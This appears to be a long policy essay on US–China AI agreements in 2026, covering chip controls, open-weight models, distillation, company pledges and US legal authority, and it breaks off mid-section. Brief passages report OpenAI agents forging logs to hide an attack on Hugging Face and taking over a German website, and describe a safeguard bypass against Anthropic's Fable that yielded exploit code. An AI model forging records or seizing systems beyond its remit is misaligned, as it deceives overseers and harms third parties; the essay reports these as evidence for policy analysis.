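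Recent trouble at two Chinese developers suggests that restricting access to chips can slow AI development. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, uses license requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centers abroad. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. Its rival Z.ai may have to delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until 2027. Both companies publish their models' weights, but they need scarce chips to produce them. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans, so the exact delays are uncertain.

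Because few companies develop the most capable models, governments can more easily keep promises that they can carry out before a model leaves its developer. They could require tests of these models, or make a company protect its weights against theft, without supervising the millions of people who will eventually use the product. The small number of developers helps much less with promises about what happens after a model leaves its developer, since running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

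Developers are also learning to get more capability from smaller models. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model designed to match models roughly three to four times its size. A rule that covered only the biggest training runs might miss such a model.

### Publishing the weights

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it, and cannot recall it by taking the file off its own website. The developer also loses most of its safeguards. A company that sells access can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can run filters and account checks on its own servers. Those filters and checks do not come with the weights, and a user can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Some open models attempt dangerous tasks with little effort from the user. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards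 and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Open release also creates owners in countries outside any US–China agreement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that companies and governments would be able to customize Kimi K3 and run it on their own systems. Developers have built more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to Hugging Face's autumn report, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) ("Hugging Face report: Chinese models lead open-source AI worldwide, 2 to 5 months behind closed models"). The introduction to Mozilla's *The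 State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnosing diseased cassava leaves on phones without a signal. Most such uses are harmless, but if Washington and Beijing agreed to stop developers from publishing capable models, people like these would lose future versions without having had a say.

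Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that open models also make people safer. When closed American models refused to help his staff during the summer's break-in, they turned to Z.ai's open model, GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports his claim that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organization SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

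Delangue's business depends on open models, but the attack on his company and the problem with the closed models were both real. The incident is a good argument for giving defenders capable tools but a weaker one for giving everybody the same tools, since a closed developer could offer vetted defenders a less restricted version. Hickey suggests something similar for researchers who work on dangerous subjects. But a small hospital or a company in a poor country might struggle to pass the vetting.

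Beijing's case for open-source AI is mostly about development. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source cooperation and help for developing countries, which might otherwise have to rent AI from foreign companies. Chinese plans to restrict foreign access to the country's top models suggest that Beijing's support has limits. Washington has used export orders to restrict access to American models, but according to Mozilla, it debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it.

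### How far open models trail

The gap between open and closed models is usually measured by how long an open model takes to match a closed model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 3, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Hugging Face's autumn report gives a lag of two to five months. Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, so the gap has not been closing steadily.

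Open models are further behind in hacking, which matters more for the access promise. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability in October 2026 and found that the best open one, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK institute measured a gap of four to seven months for the older GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open models.

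The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 gives a practical example of such a lag. The testers had models attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so about 20 times. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the completed attack is evidence of a threat to small, badly protected organizations rather than to well-defended ones.

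Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model, could build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Such a model can evidently be dangerous while months behind the frontier. If the two governments defined dangerous models by a specific ability, open models would probably reach it within a year of the first closed model to do so. If they instead counted only models close to the frontier, today's dangerous models would no longer count once the frontier advanced.

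### Distillation and the Moonshot dispute

The gap may be small partly because developers can learn from one another's products. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a more capable model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer can do this as an ordinary customer, without access to the other model's weights.

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3. The administration also accused the company of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had gone into Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in mid-July, and AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot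 would have had time to use Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some of them pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations.

Later reporting makes it more plausible that distillation matters to Chinese developers in general. One of The Business Times' sources said that American companies' improved safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which would be unlikely if Z.ai had not been using it. This does not show that Moonshot copied Fable 5, and the American accusation remains unproven on the public evidence.

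The dispute raises a practical difficulty for an agreement, because a company can guard its weights perfectly and still lose some of a model's abilities through the answers it sells. A single question asked for distillation looks much like any other customer's, so the company has to look for suspicious patterns across many accounts. The two governments would also start from opposite complaints. Washington regards Chinese access to American models as a threat in itself, while the access promise would require it to cooperate with Beijing against criminals and terrorists.

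### What spread does to the three promises

Civilian use of AI hardly affects the nuclear-control promise, because who authorizes a launch does not depend on whether students and banks use similar models. Vaynman and Volpe recommend that governments facing a dead-zone technology try to manage behavior rather than limit capabilities, and the promise does roughly that. They acknowledge that other states can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. This drawback is very serious for nuclear weapons, but it comes from the secrecy of nuclear command and would exist even if civilians had never used AI.

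The incident-notice promise also concerns behavior, and it needs no inspectors. The government that sends the notice decides how much to reveal. But somebody must first find out what happened, which is harder with open models. After an incident with a closed model, the developer can search its records. If a criminal group runs an altered copy of an open model on its own server, the developer has no records to search, and neither government may know which model was involved. The promise can still cover incidents that the authorities discover by other means, but it will miss more incidents as capable open models spread.

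A promise to restrict access to models is weakened most. Developers of closed models must also guard against distillation, and each capable open release adds another model that nobody can withdraw.

Yet violations of a ban on publishing dangerous weights would be unusually easy to detect, because anybody could download the model and test it. Governments might also be able to test a model before its weights are published. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They could do this because the company had already made the model available in other ways.

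Getting both sides to accept the ban would be harder. The leading closed developers are American, while Chinese companies make most of the popular open models, so China would give up more. The two countries also could not enforce the ban alone. A public consortium in Switzerland has already trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, training data and code. That model poses no threat, but an agreement between only the United States and China would not cover a more capable successor.

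## Who can make the promise

In Paris on November 9, 2026, the leaders of six countries and the heads of ten AI companies signed the same declaration on AI safety. Some of its promises come from governments, some from companies and some from both together. Normally, only officials would sign an agreement between the United States and China, even if OpenAI or Alibaba had to do most of the work of keeping it.

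### Parties, signers and advisers

A party to an agreement owes its duties directly to the other parties and answers to them if it breaches those duties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A second convention, from 1986, deals with treaties made by international organizations such as the United Nations, but neither provides for companies as parties. China has joined the 1969 convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law.

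The International Court of Justice ruled in 1952 that Iran's 1933 concession agreement with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was not a treaty. Iran had nationalized the company, and Britain argued that the agreement was a treaty as well as a contract, partly because the League of Nations had helped to bring it about. The court found that Iran had made the agreement with the company, so it owed Britain nothing under it.

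One practical reason to leave treaties to states is that a government can pass laws, license exports and send the police, while a company can manage only its own business. OpenAI could promise to screen its own customers for criminals, but it has no power over its competitors' customers.

This rule is less of an obstacle to a US–China understanding on AI than it may seem. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the incident channel agreed in September are political commitments. International law does not stop a company from signing a political text alongside a state, so governments leave companies out by choice.

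A company that signs a pledge makes a public promise about its own conduct. When a company advises a delegation, its engineer may sit with the government's negotiators, as telephone companies' staff have long done at the International Telecommunication Union, but the head of the delegation decides what to say. Companies are even less involved in a consultation, where officials ask for their views and may ignore the answers.

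### What a company's signature binds

At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a policy stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights, which is a large part of what the access promise would require. But each company chooses its own level, whereas the access promise needs one that both governments accept.

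Seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance of China, a body close to the country's industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier risks. These commitments overlap a good deal with the Seoul text, but they set no level of risk at which a company must stop.

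| Pledge | Companies that signed | Chinese companies among them |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai); 01.AI and MiniMax joined later |
| Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 | 17 | All of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 | None |

Z.ai, which makes the open GLM models, has obligations under both 2024 pledges. It was slow to act on the first, made in Seoul. In 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published the kind of policy promised there, and none was Chinese.

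Governments and companies together signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a 2026 declaration. In the text published on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. They also agree to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much discretion over when to do so. They make no promise on open-weight models, and only acknowledge the danger that users will strip out safeguards and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open development.

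The part most relevant to the incident-notice promise is a joint commitment by policymakers, researchers and developers to share information and build early-warning systems. The signers recognize the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing news of serious ones among companies, among governments, and between companies and governments. They only explore whether a mechanism for this would help.

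The list of signers was still changing as governments published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the areas where the signers want quick results. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The two largest American closed-model companies therefore accepted duties that their own government did not accept.

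A pledge like this binds, at most, the company that signs it. Inflection AI signed in Seoul two months after Microsoft had hired its chief executive and most of its staff, and Inflection's pledge did not cover their work at Microsoft. By contrast, the inspectors kept their right to watch the gates at Magna after Hercules sold the plant, because the US government had made the promise. A company's pledge also cannot bind people who have already downloaded its model's weights. American consumer law gives pledges some force, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose public promises deceive their customers. But Beijing could not invoke that law if an American company broke its pledge.

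### What negotiators have to ask the companies

Governments can make promises but often lack the knowledge to judge what they are promising. Asia Society calls this the expertise–authority gap. In both countries, the people who know most about testing frontier models have little power over developers, and the agencies with that power lack the skills to test the models.

CAISI has more testing experts than any other part of the US government, but it cannot stop a release or demand to see a model. The Treasury leads the talks with China because Bessent has the president's confidence and already ran the trade negotiations. It has few staff for AI and no history of working on it. In China, several agencies share responsibility, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier models.

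Hiring from the companies is an obvious remedy, but the White House has made it harder. In April 2026 it forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. His successor came from the Energy Department. Officials' ties to the companies they test are a reasonable concern, but a government that excludes people with such ties will struggle to find anyone who has worked on a frontier model.

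The cryptography findings of 2026 show how much a government may depend on companies for the facts. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The government had already referred to the discoveries in an announcement on December 2. The companies say the public faces no immediate threat, and they are keeping their methods secret.

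These weaknesses were discoveries rather than incidents, but a government would face much the same problem with an AI accident. Washington learned of them because two companies reported them, and the companies cite no law that required this. They say they reported promptly but are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check how long they took. If the incident-notice promise had covered such findings, the American duty to tell China promptly would have depended on what the companies considered prompt. Washington might also have been reluctant to tell a rival about a weakness before repairing its own systems.

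However, companies do not hold all the relevant knowledge. According to Asia Society, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in top-secret facilities since April 2024. They combined the agency's knowledge of which answers would help someone build a bomb with Anthropic's knowledge of how the model works to develop a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. Other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

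Accounts of the May 2024 Geneva meeting disagree about who lacked expertise. Asia Society blames the collapse of the channel mainly on both sides' reliance on general diplomatic and security officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the American team as technical experts who met Chinese political officials and ended up discussing trade and politics. The leaders of the American delegation were officials responsible for technology, so each description has some basis. Both accounts support sending people who understand the models along with people who can commit their government.

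### Executives, go-betweens and self-policing

Company leaders are already often present around these negotiations. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple traveled to Beijing for Trump's meeting with Xi in May 2026, which ended without a signed agreement on AI. In June, France invited AI executives to a working lunch with the G7 leaders. The organizers of the White House dinner for Xi in September expected Huang, Cook and Sam Altman of OpenAI to attend (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

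The UN Security Council heard from AI companies on September 23. Xinhua's Chinese-language report lists four invited speakers: the scientist Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clement Delangue of Hugging Face. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) had reported the same day that representatives of DeepSeek and Moonshot were also expected to brief the Council. Neither company is on Xinhua's list, so the Chinese view seems to have come only from Beijing's ambassador.

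The American executives asked for more rules than the US government wanted. Altman called for common standards to measure capabilities and risks, and for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and experts could share information about new threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei wanted to start with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify one another's commitments and, after that, a global alert system. Roytburg reports that Altman also told the Council that OpenAI had slowed development before and would do so again.

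Employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and other American developers had already called for "pacing the frontier", or managing the speed of AI development. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed the industry's slowdown proposal as fearmongering. Chinese officials have some reason to be suspicious, because a slowdown would benefit whoever was ahead when it began. A blog linked to Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries' models.

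Other contacts take place in private. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reports that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the September talks. Mundie co-chairs a Track II dialogue on AI between the two countries and wrote a book about AI with Kissinger and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Microsoft has unusually close ties to Beijing for a foreign technology company. Guardrails for AI also came up in Beijing in late August at a Track 1.5 meeting, which mixes officials with outsiders.

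A go-between like Mundie can find out whether the other side would accept an idea before anyone has to defend it in public. He can also explain to officials what a company could do. But he cannot commit the US government or any AI developer, and a government can disown him if the conversation goes badly.

According to a single anonymous source in Chen's report, Washington suggested before the September talks asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI. The report does not explain what the labs would have to do. One advantage of the idea is that closed developers can see suspicious accounts on their own systems and could warn one another much faster than two foreign ministries could exchange notes. Another is that neither government would need a new law.

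The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence against relying on self-policing alone. Chen reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face forged logs to try to hide what they had done. In the spring, a group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. A company that cannot keep track of its own agents would struggle to reassure a foreign government. China had also expressed concern about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. An American offer to let the labs regulate themselves would do little to address that concern.

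### Chemical makers and drug companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons and allows international inspectors into commercial plants. Chemical companies helped work out how those inspections would operate. At a 1989 conference of governments and industry in Canberra, chemical makers declared their support for a ban. Some companies also opened their plants for trial inspections, which showed negotiators which records an inspector needed and which would reveal a manufacturing process.

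Industry representatives pressed for rules on confidential information and for thresholds that would exempt plants with only tiny amounts of a listed chemical. In return, governments gained a powerful ally. When the US Senate debated the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association campaigned for approval. It warned that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that did not join. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, and Congress passed a law the next year applying it to American companies.

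The companies had commercial motives for supporting the convention. News that Iraq had made chemical weapons with imported ingredients had embarrassed the industry, and the convention gave its members protection from blame and access to markets. The 1991 Gulf War and the end of the Cold War also made governments more willing to agree, but industry support removed an objection that could easily have defeated the convention in the Senate.

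From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and plants and accept visits to them. American drug makers, through their trade association, opposed routine visits because they feared losing trade secrets. The value of a new drug may lie in a microbe strain or production method that a visitor could recognize. In July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text. He argued that it would do little to catch cheats and would put both national security and confidential business information at risk.

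The Bush administration had its own reasons to refuse, including its wish to protect secret biodefense research. The drug companies probably did not decide the matter, but no industry lobby was asking the administration to stay in the talks.

The technologies also differed. A chemical arsenal requires tons of material, so an inspector can compare a plant's equipment and stocks with what it has declared. A dangerous microbe can grow from a sample in a small vial. AI models are more like the microbe, since anybody with a copy can make more, and developers guard their methods closely. An agreement that sent inspectors into AI laboratories would meet the same objection that drug makers raised. The incident-notice promise needs no inspectors, so companies have less reason to resist it. Trial exercises could still help. The two governments could ask developers to rehearse an imaginary incident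 and see which facts they could share within a few hours without revealing how their models work.

### Companies, governments or each country on its own

*The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, makes the best-known argument for giving companies a larger role. It argues that AI companies have a kind of sovereignty over the digital world because they decide what their systems can do and who may use them. Bremmer and Suleyman think rules written by governments alone would be slow and ill-informed, and that companies could work around them. They therefore want companies to take part in negotiations, even if this weakens the states' traditional monopoly. Suleyman was running Inflection AI at the time, so he was arguing for a larger role for companies like his own.

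Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model supports their description. In April 2026 the company announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected organizations so they could repair their systems. The group grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries but included no Chinese organizations. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Anthropic made on its own the sort of decision that governments would make under the access promise.

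Two months later, an episode involving the same company supported leaving the promise to states. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards, and the company took Fable off the public market. The government later lifted its controls on Fable but continued to limit the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic may have had better information about the model, but the government made the final decision about who could use it.

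Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that states should decide on AI controls at the national level and that any talks should be between governments. Russia has an obvious interest in that position because it has little say over American or Chinese companies. The position also makes sense as a way to assign responsibility. If an American company's system damaged a Chinese hospital, Beijing would want to complain to someone who could investigate and compel a remedy. A company that had signed the agreement as an equal could dispute its terms, or leave when they became burdensome.

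Some specialists doubt that a binding agreement is the right aim for now. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would happen inside each country. In talks, the two countries would exchange warnings and testing methods, and each would learn how seriously the other takes a given danger.

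Sheehan does not ask either government to trust the other's intentions. American officials could not take a Chinese claim to be testing for some risk at face value, but a long conversation would reveal whether Chinese experts had thought it through. To limit the danger of helping a rival, he suggests sharing methods that improve safety much more than capability, such as a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

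MacCarthy and Schonander also want an exchange between experts instead of a negotiation. They would keep export controls and pressure on China's open models out of it. Like Sheehan, they worry that bargaining would turn safety into a concession that each side made reluctantly and tried to trade for something else. They cite the Lima statement as a model, because neither president made keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons conditional on the other doing the same. The presidents had to negotiate only when and how to announce their position.

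This account is persuasive for the nuclear-control promise, which each government has good reason to keep whatever the other does. It is less persuasive for the incident-notice promise, because each government benefits only if the other sends warnings. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for a commitment to get in touch about urgent events, but in July they thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was unrealistic for the next phase of talks. The incident channel agreed in September has no red lines, but it shows that somewhat more was possible than they expected.

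Acting in parallel is hardest for the access promise. If China alone stopped its companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models, those companies would lose users to developers elsewhere, and criminals would turn to another country's models. Beijing would have much more reason to act if Washington accepted the same restriction, but a shared restriction would require the bargain that Sheehan and the others want to avoid.

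There is a good case for making governments the only parties to an agreement and giving companies a formal role as advisers. Governments can compel companies that refuse to cooperate, and companies can tell negotiators which promises are feasible. Company pledges can then cover details that a short agreement between presidents would leave out, such as whom an engineer should call at night.

### Objections to a seat for companies

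Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company, and many countries that would live with the results have no such company to speak for them. Altman told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The guests at these meetings may also have different priorities from the governments. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in written consultations before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

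This is a strong objection to companies as parties but a weaker one to companies as advisers, since officials still make the decision and are accountable for it. But an adviser whose advice nobody else can check may in practice shape much of that decision. Governments could reduce that risk by also consulting independent testers and academics, and by telling the public whom they consulted.

A related worry is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the extensive testing and verification requirements that Altman and Amodei want. Altman's and Amodei's companies sell closed models, and costly safety rules could weaken competitors that give models away. Nvidia's interest is even plainer, because when Huang traveled to Beijing, the company was trying to sell H200 chips to about ten Chinese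 firms that Washington had cleared to buy up to 75,000 each.

Self-interest does not always make for bad rules. Chemical makers profited from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it still led to the destruction of the declared stockpiles. Including competing companies also helps. The signers of the Paris Call include Hugging Face and Mistral AI, which depend on open models, and the developers acknowledged both the benefits and the danger of open weights, though they promised nothing about either. The list of signers does not suggest that two closed developers were trying to shut everyone else out, but the vague wording on outside testing probably suited all the signers.

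Antitrust law is a more technical obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that warn one another about an attack run little risk, and in 2015 Congress gave temporary legal protection to those that share information about cyber threats. But if OpenAI, Google and Alibaba agreed to hold back every model above some level of ability, a customer could argue that they had conspired to limit supply, and their good intentions would not necessarily be a defense.

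A government order can shield companies from antitrust liability when they coordinate. American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, and the makers replied that Chinese law had required them to coordinate. After more than 15 years of litigation, a US appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 out of respect for China's legal system. American developers could not count on the same defense at home, because a request from the White House is not a law. Before jointly promising to restrict their models, they would probably want an exemption from Congress or at least a letter from the Justice Department stating its enforcement intentions. The self-policing proposal would have needed one of these once it went beyond sharing warnings.

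The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for Americans to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Prosecutors have brought only two cases under it, both before the Civil War, and neither led to a conviction. A go-between who tests Washington's own proposals, as Mundie reportedly did, is unlikely to be prosecuted.

A Chinese official who hears one thing from Bessent and another from a visiting executive may not know which is American policy. The US government could prevent this confusion by telling Beijing which private contacts it has approved and by repeating any serious offer through official channels. A developer that made its own arrangement with a Chinese company would also need to comply with export controls, because a useful description of how a model went wrong could reveal technical details that the developer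 cannot legally send abroad.

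## How the United States could carry out a promise about its AI companies

An agreement with China would bind the United States but not OpenAI or Anthropic. To keep a promise about their models, the president would need legal power over the companies, and whether he has it depends on what the promise requires of them. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic take two of the world's most capable models offline within hours, but no federal law requires a developer to tell the government when its own model breaks into someone's computers.

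### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

A president can make an international promise as a treaty, an executive agreement or a political commitment. Only the first two bind the country under international law, but other governments may trust it less if it breaks a political commitment.

| Form | Who has to approve it | Example | How a later president can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
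| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | INF Treaty, 1987 | Usually by giving notice, as Trump did with the INF Treaty in 2019 |
| Executive agreement with Congress | The president and a majority in both houses | Interim agreement on missile launchers, 1972 | Usually by giving notice, though any law that Congress passed stays in force |
| Executive agreement by the president alone | The president | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | By giving notice |
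| Political commitment | The president or his officials | Lima understanding, 2024 | By ceasing to observe it |

Presidents made all four of the Cold War risk-reduction agreements on their own authority. But a 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for serious arms limits. None of the three sample promises would cut American forces or weapons, so a president could make any of them without the Senate, at least as a political commitment, though this wouldn't ensure that the United States could keep them.

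### What it takes to bind a company

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows that an international promise may not be enforceable in American courts. Texas police arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, and did not tell him that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. A jury sentenced him to death for murder. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans, including his. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the Supreme Court held, six to three, that Texas did not have to. The United States had an obligation under international law, but Congress had passed no law making it binding on American courts, and the president could not make it binding by himself. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, which left the United States in breach of its obligation.

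Suppose the United States promised to tell China about AI incidents, and the president relied on that promise to issue a memorandum ordering AI companies to report them. The memorandum would have the same weakness. It would need an implementing law, which is a domestic law that turns an international promise into duties for people and companies.

Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998 to carry out a treaty that chemical makers had helped to shape. The act made it a crime for anyone to make, possess or use a chemical weapon. It required companies to keep records and file reports on certain chemicals, and it opened their plants to international inspectors, with a warrant if the owner refused. It also protected confidential business information. Congress added limits of its own, letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and keeping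 samples from going to foreign laboratories. The law came 18 months after the Senate approved the convention. Inspectors did not visit American commercial plants until 2000, and in the meantime the United States was not fully keeping its promise.

Federal prosecutors later used the law against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist. She had spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who had an affair with her husband. The chemicals burned the woman's thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Six justices held that Congress had not clearly meant to treat a local assault as a chemical weapons offense, and three would have ruled that the Constitution did not allow Congress to do so.

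The constitutional objection is weaker for AI companies because they sell across state and national borders, and Congress can regulate that trade without a treaty. But *Bond* shows the risk of copying an agreement's broad definitions into a statute. If the United States and China agreed to report "serious AI incidents", Congress would still have to specify which events a company must report.

### The export order on Fable and Mythos

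On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

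Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export and takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

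The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the method gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the flaws minor and said that other public models could find them too. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit, which would mean that the order did little to reduce attackers' capabilities.

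Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are hard to reconcile without seeing the evaluation. Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, did not have to approve the letter.

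The negotiations lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. On June 26, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again (Fortune, 2026), and on June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that he could restore the controls if the company broke these commitments.

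The department had obtained a promise to report by blocking a sale, and no federal statute would have given it that promise. But the promise covers only one company, and a later secretary could let it lapse. Still, other developers took note. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month at the government's request, although Altman complained that the process was not "optimal".

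### Whether access is an export

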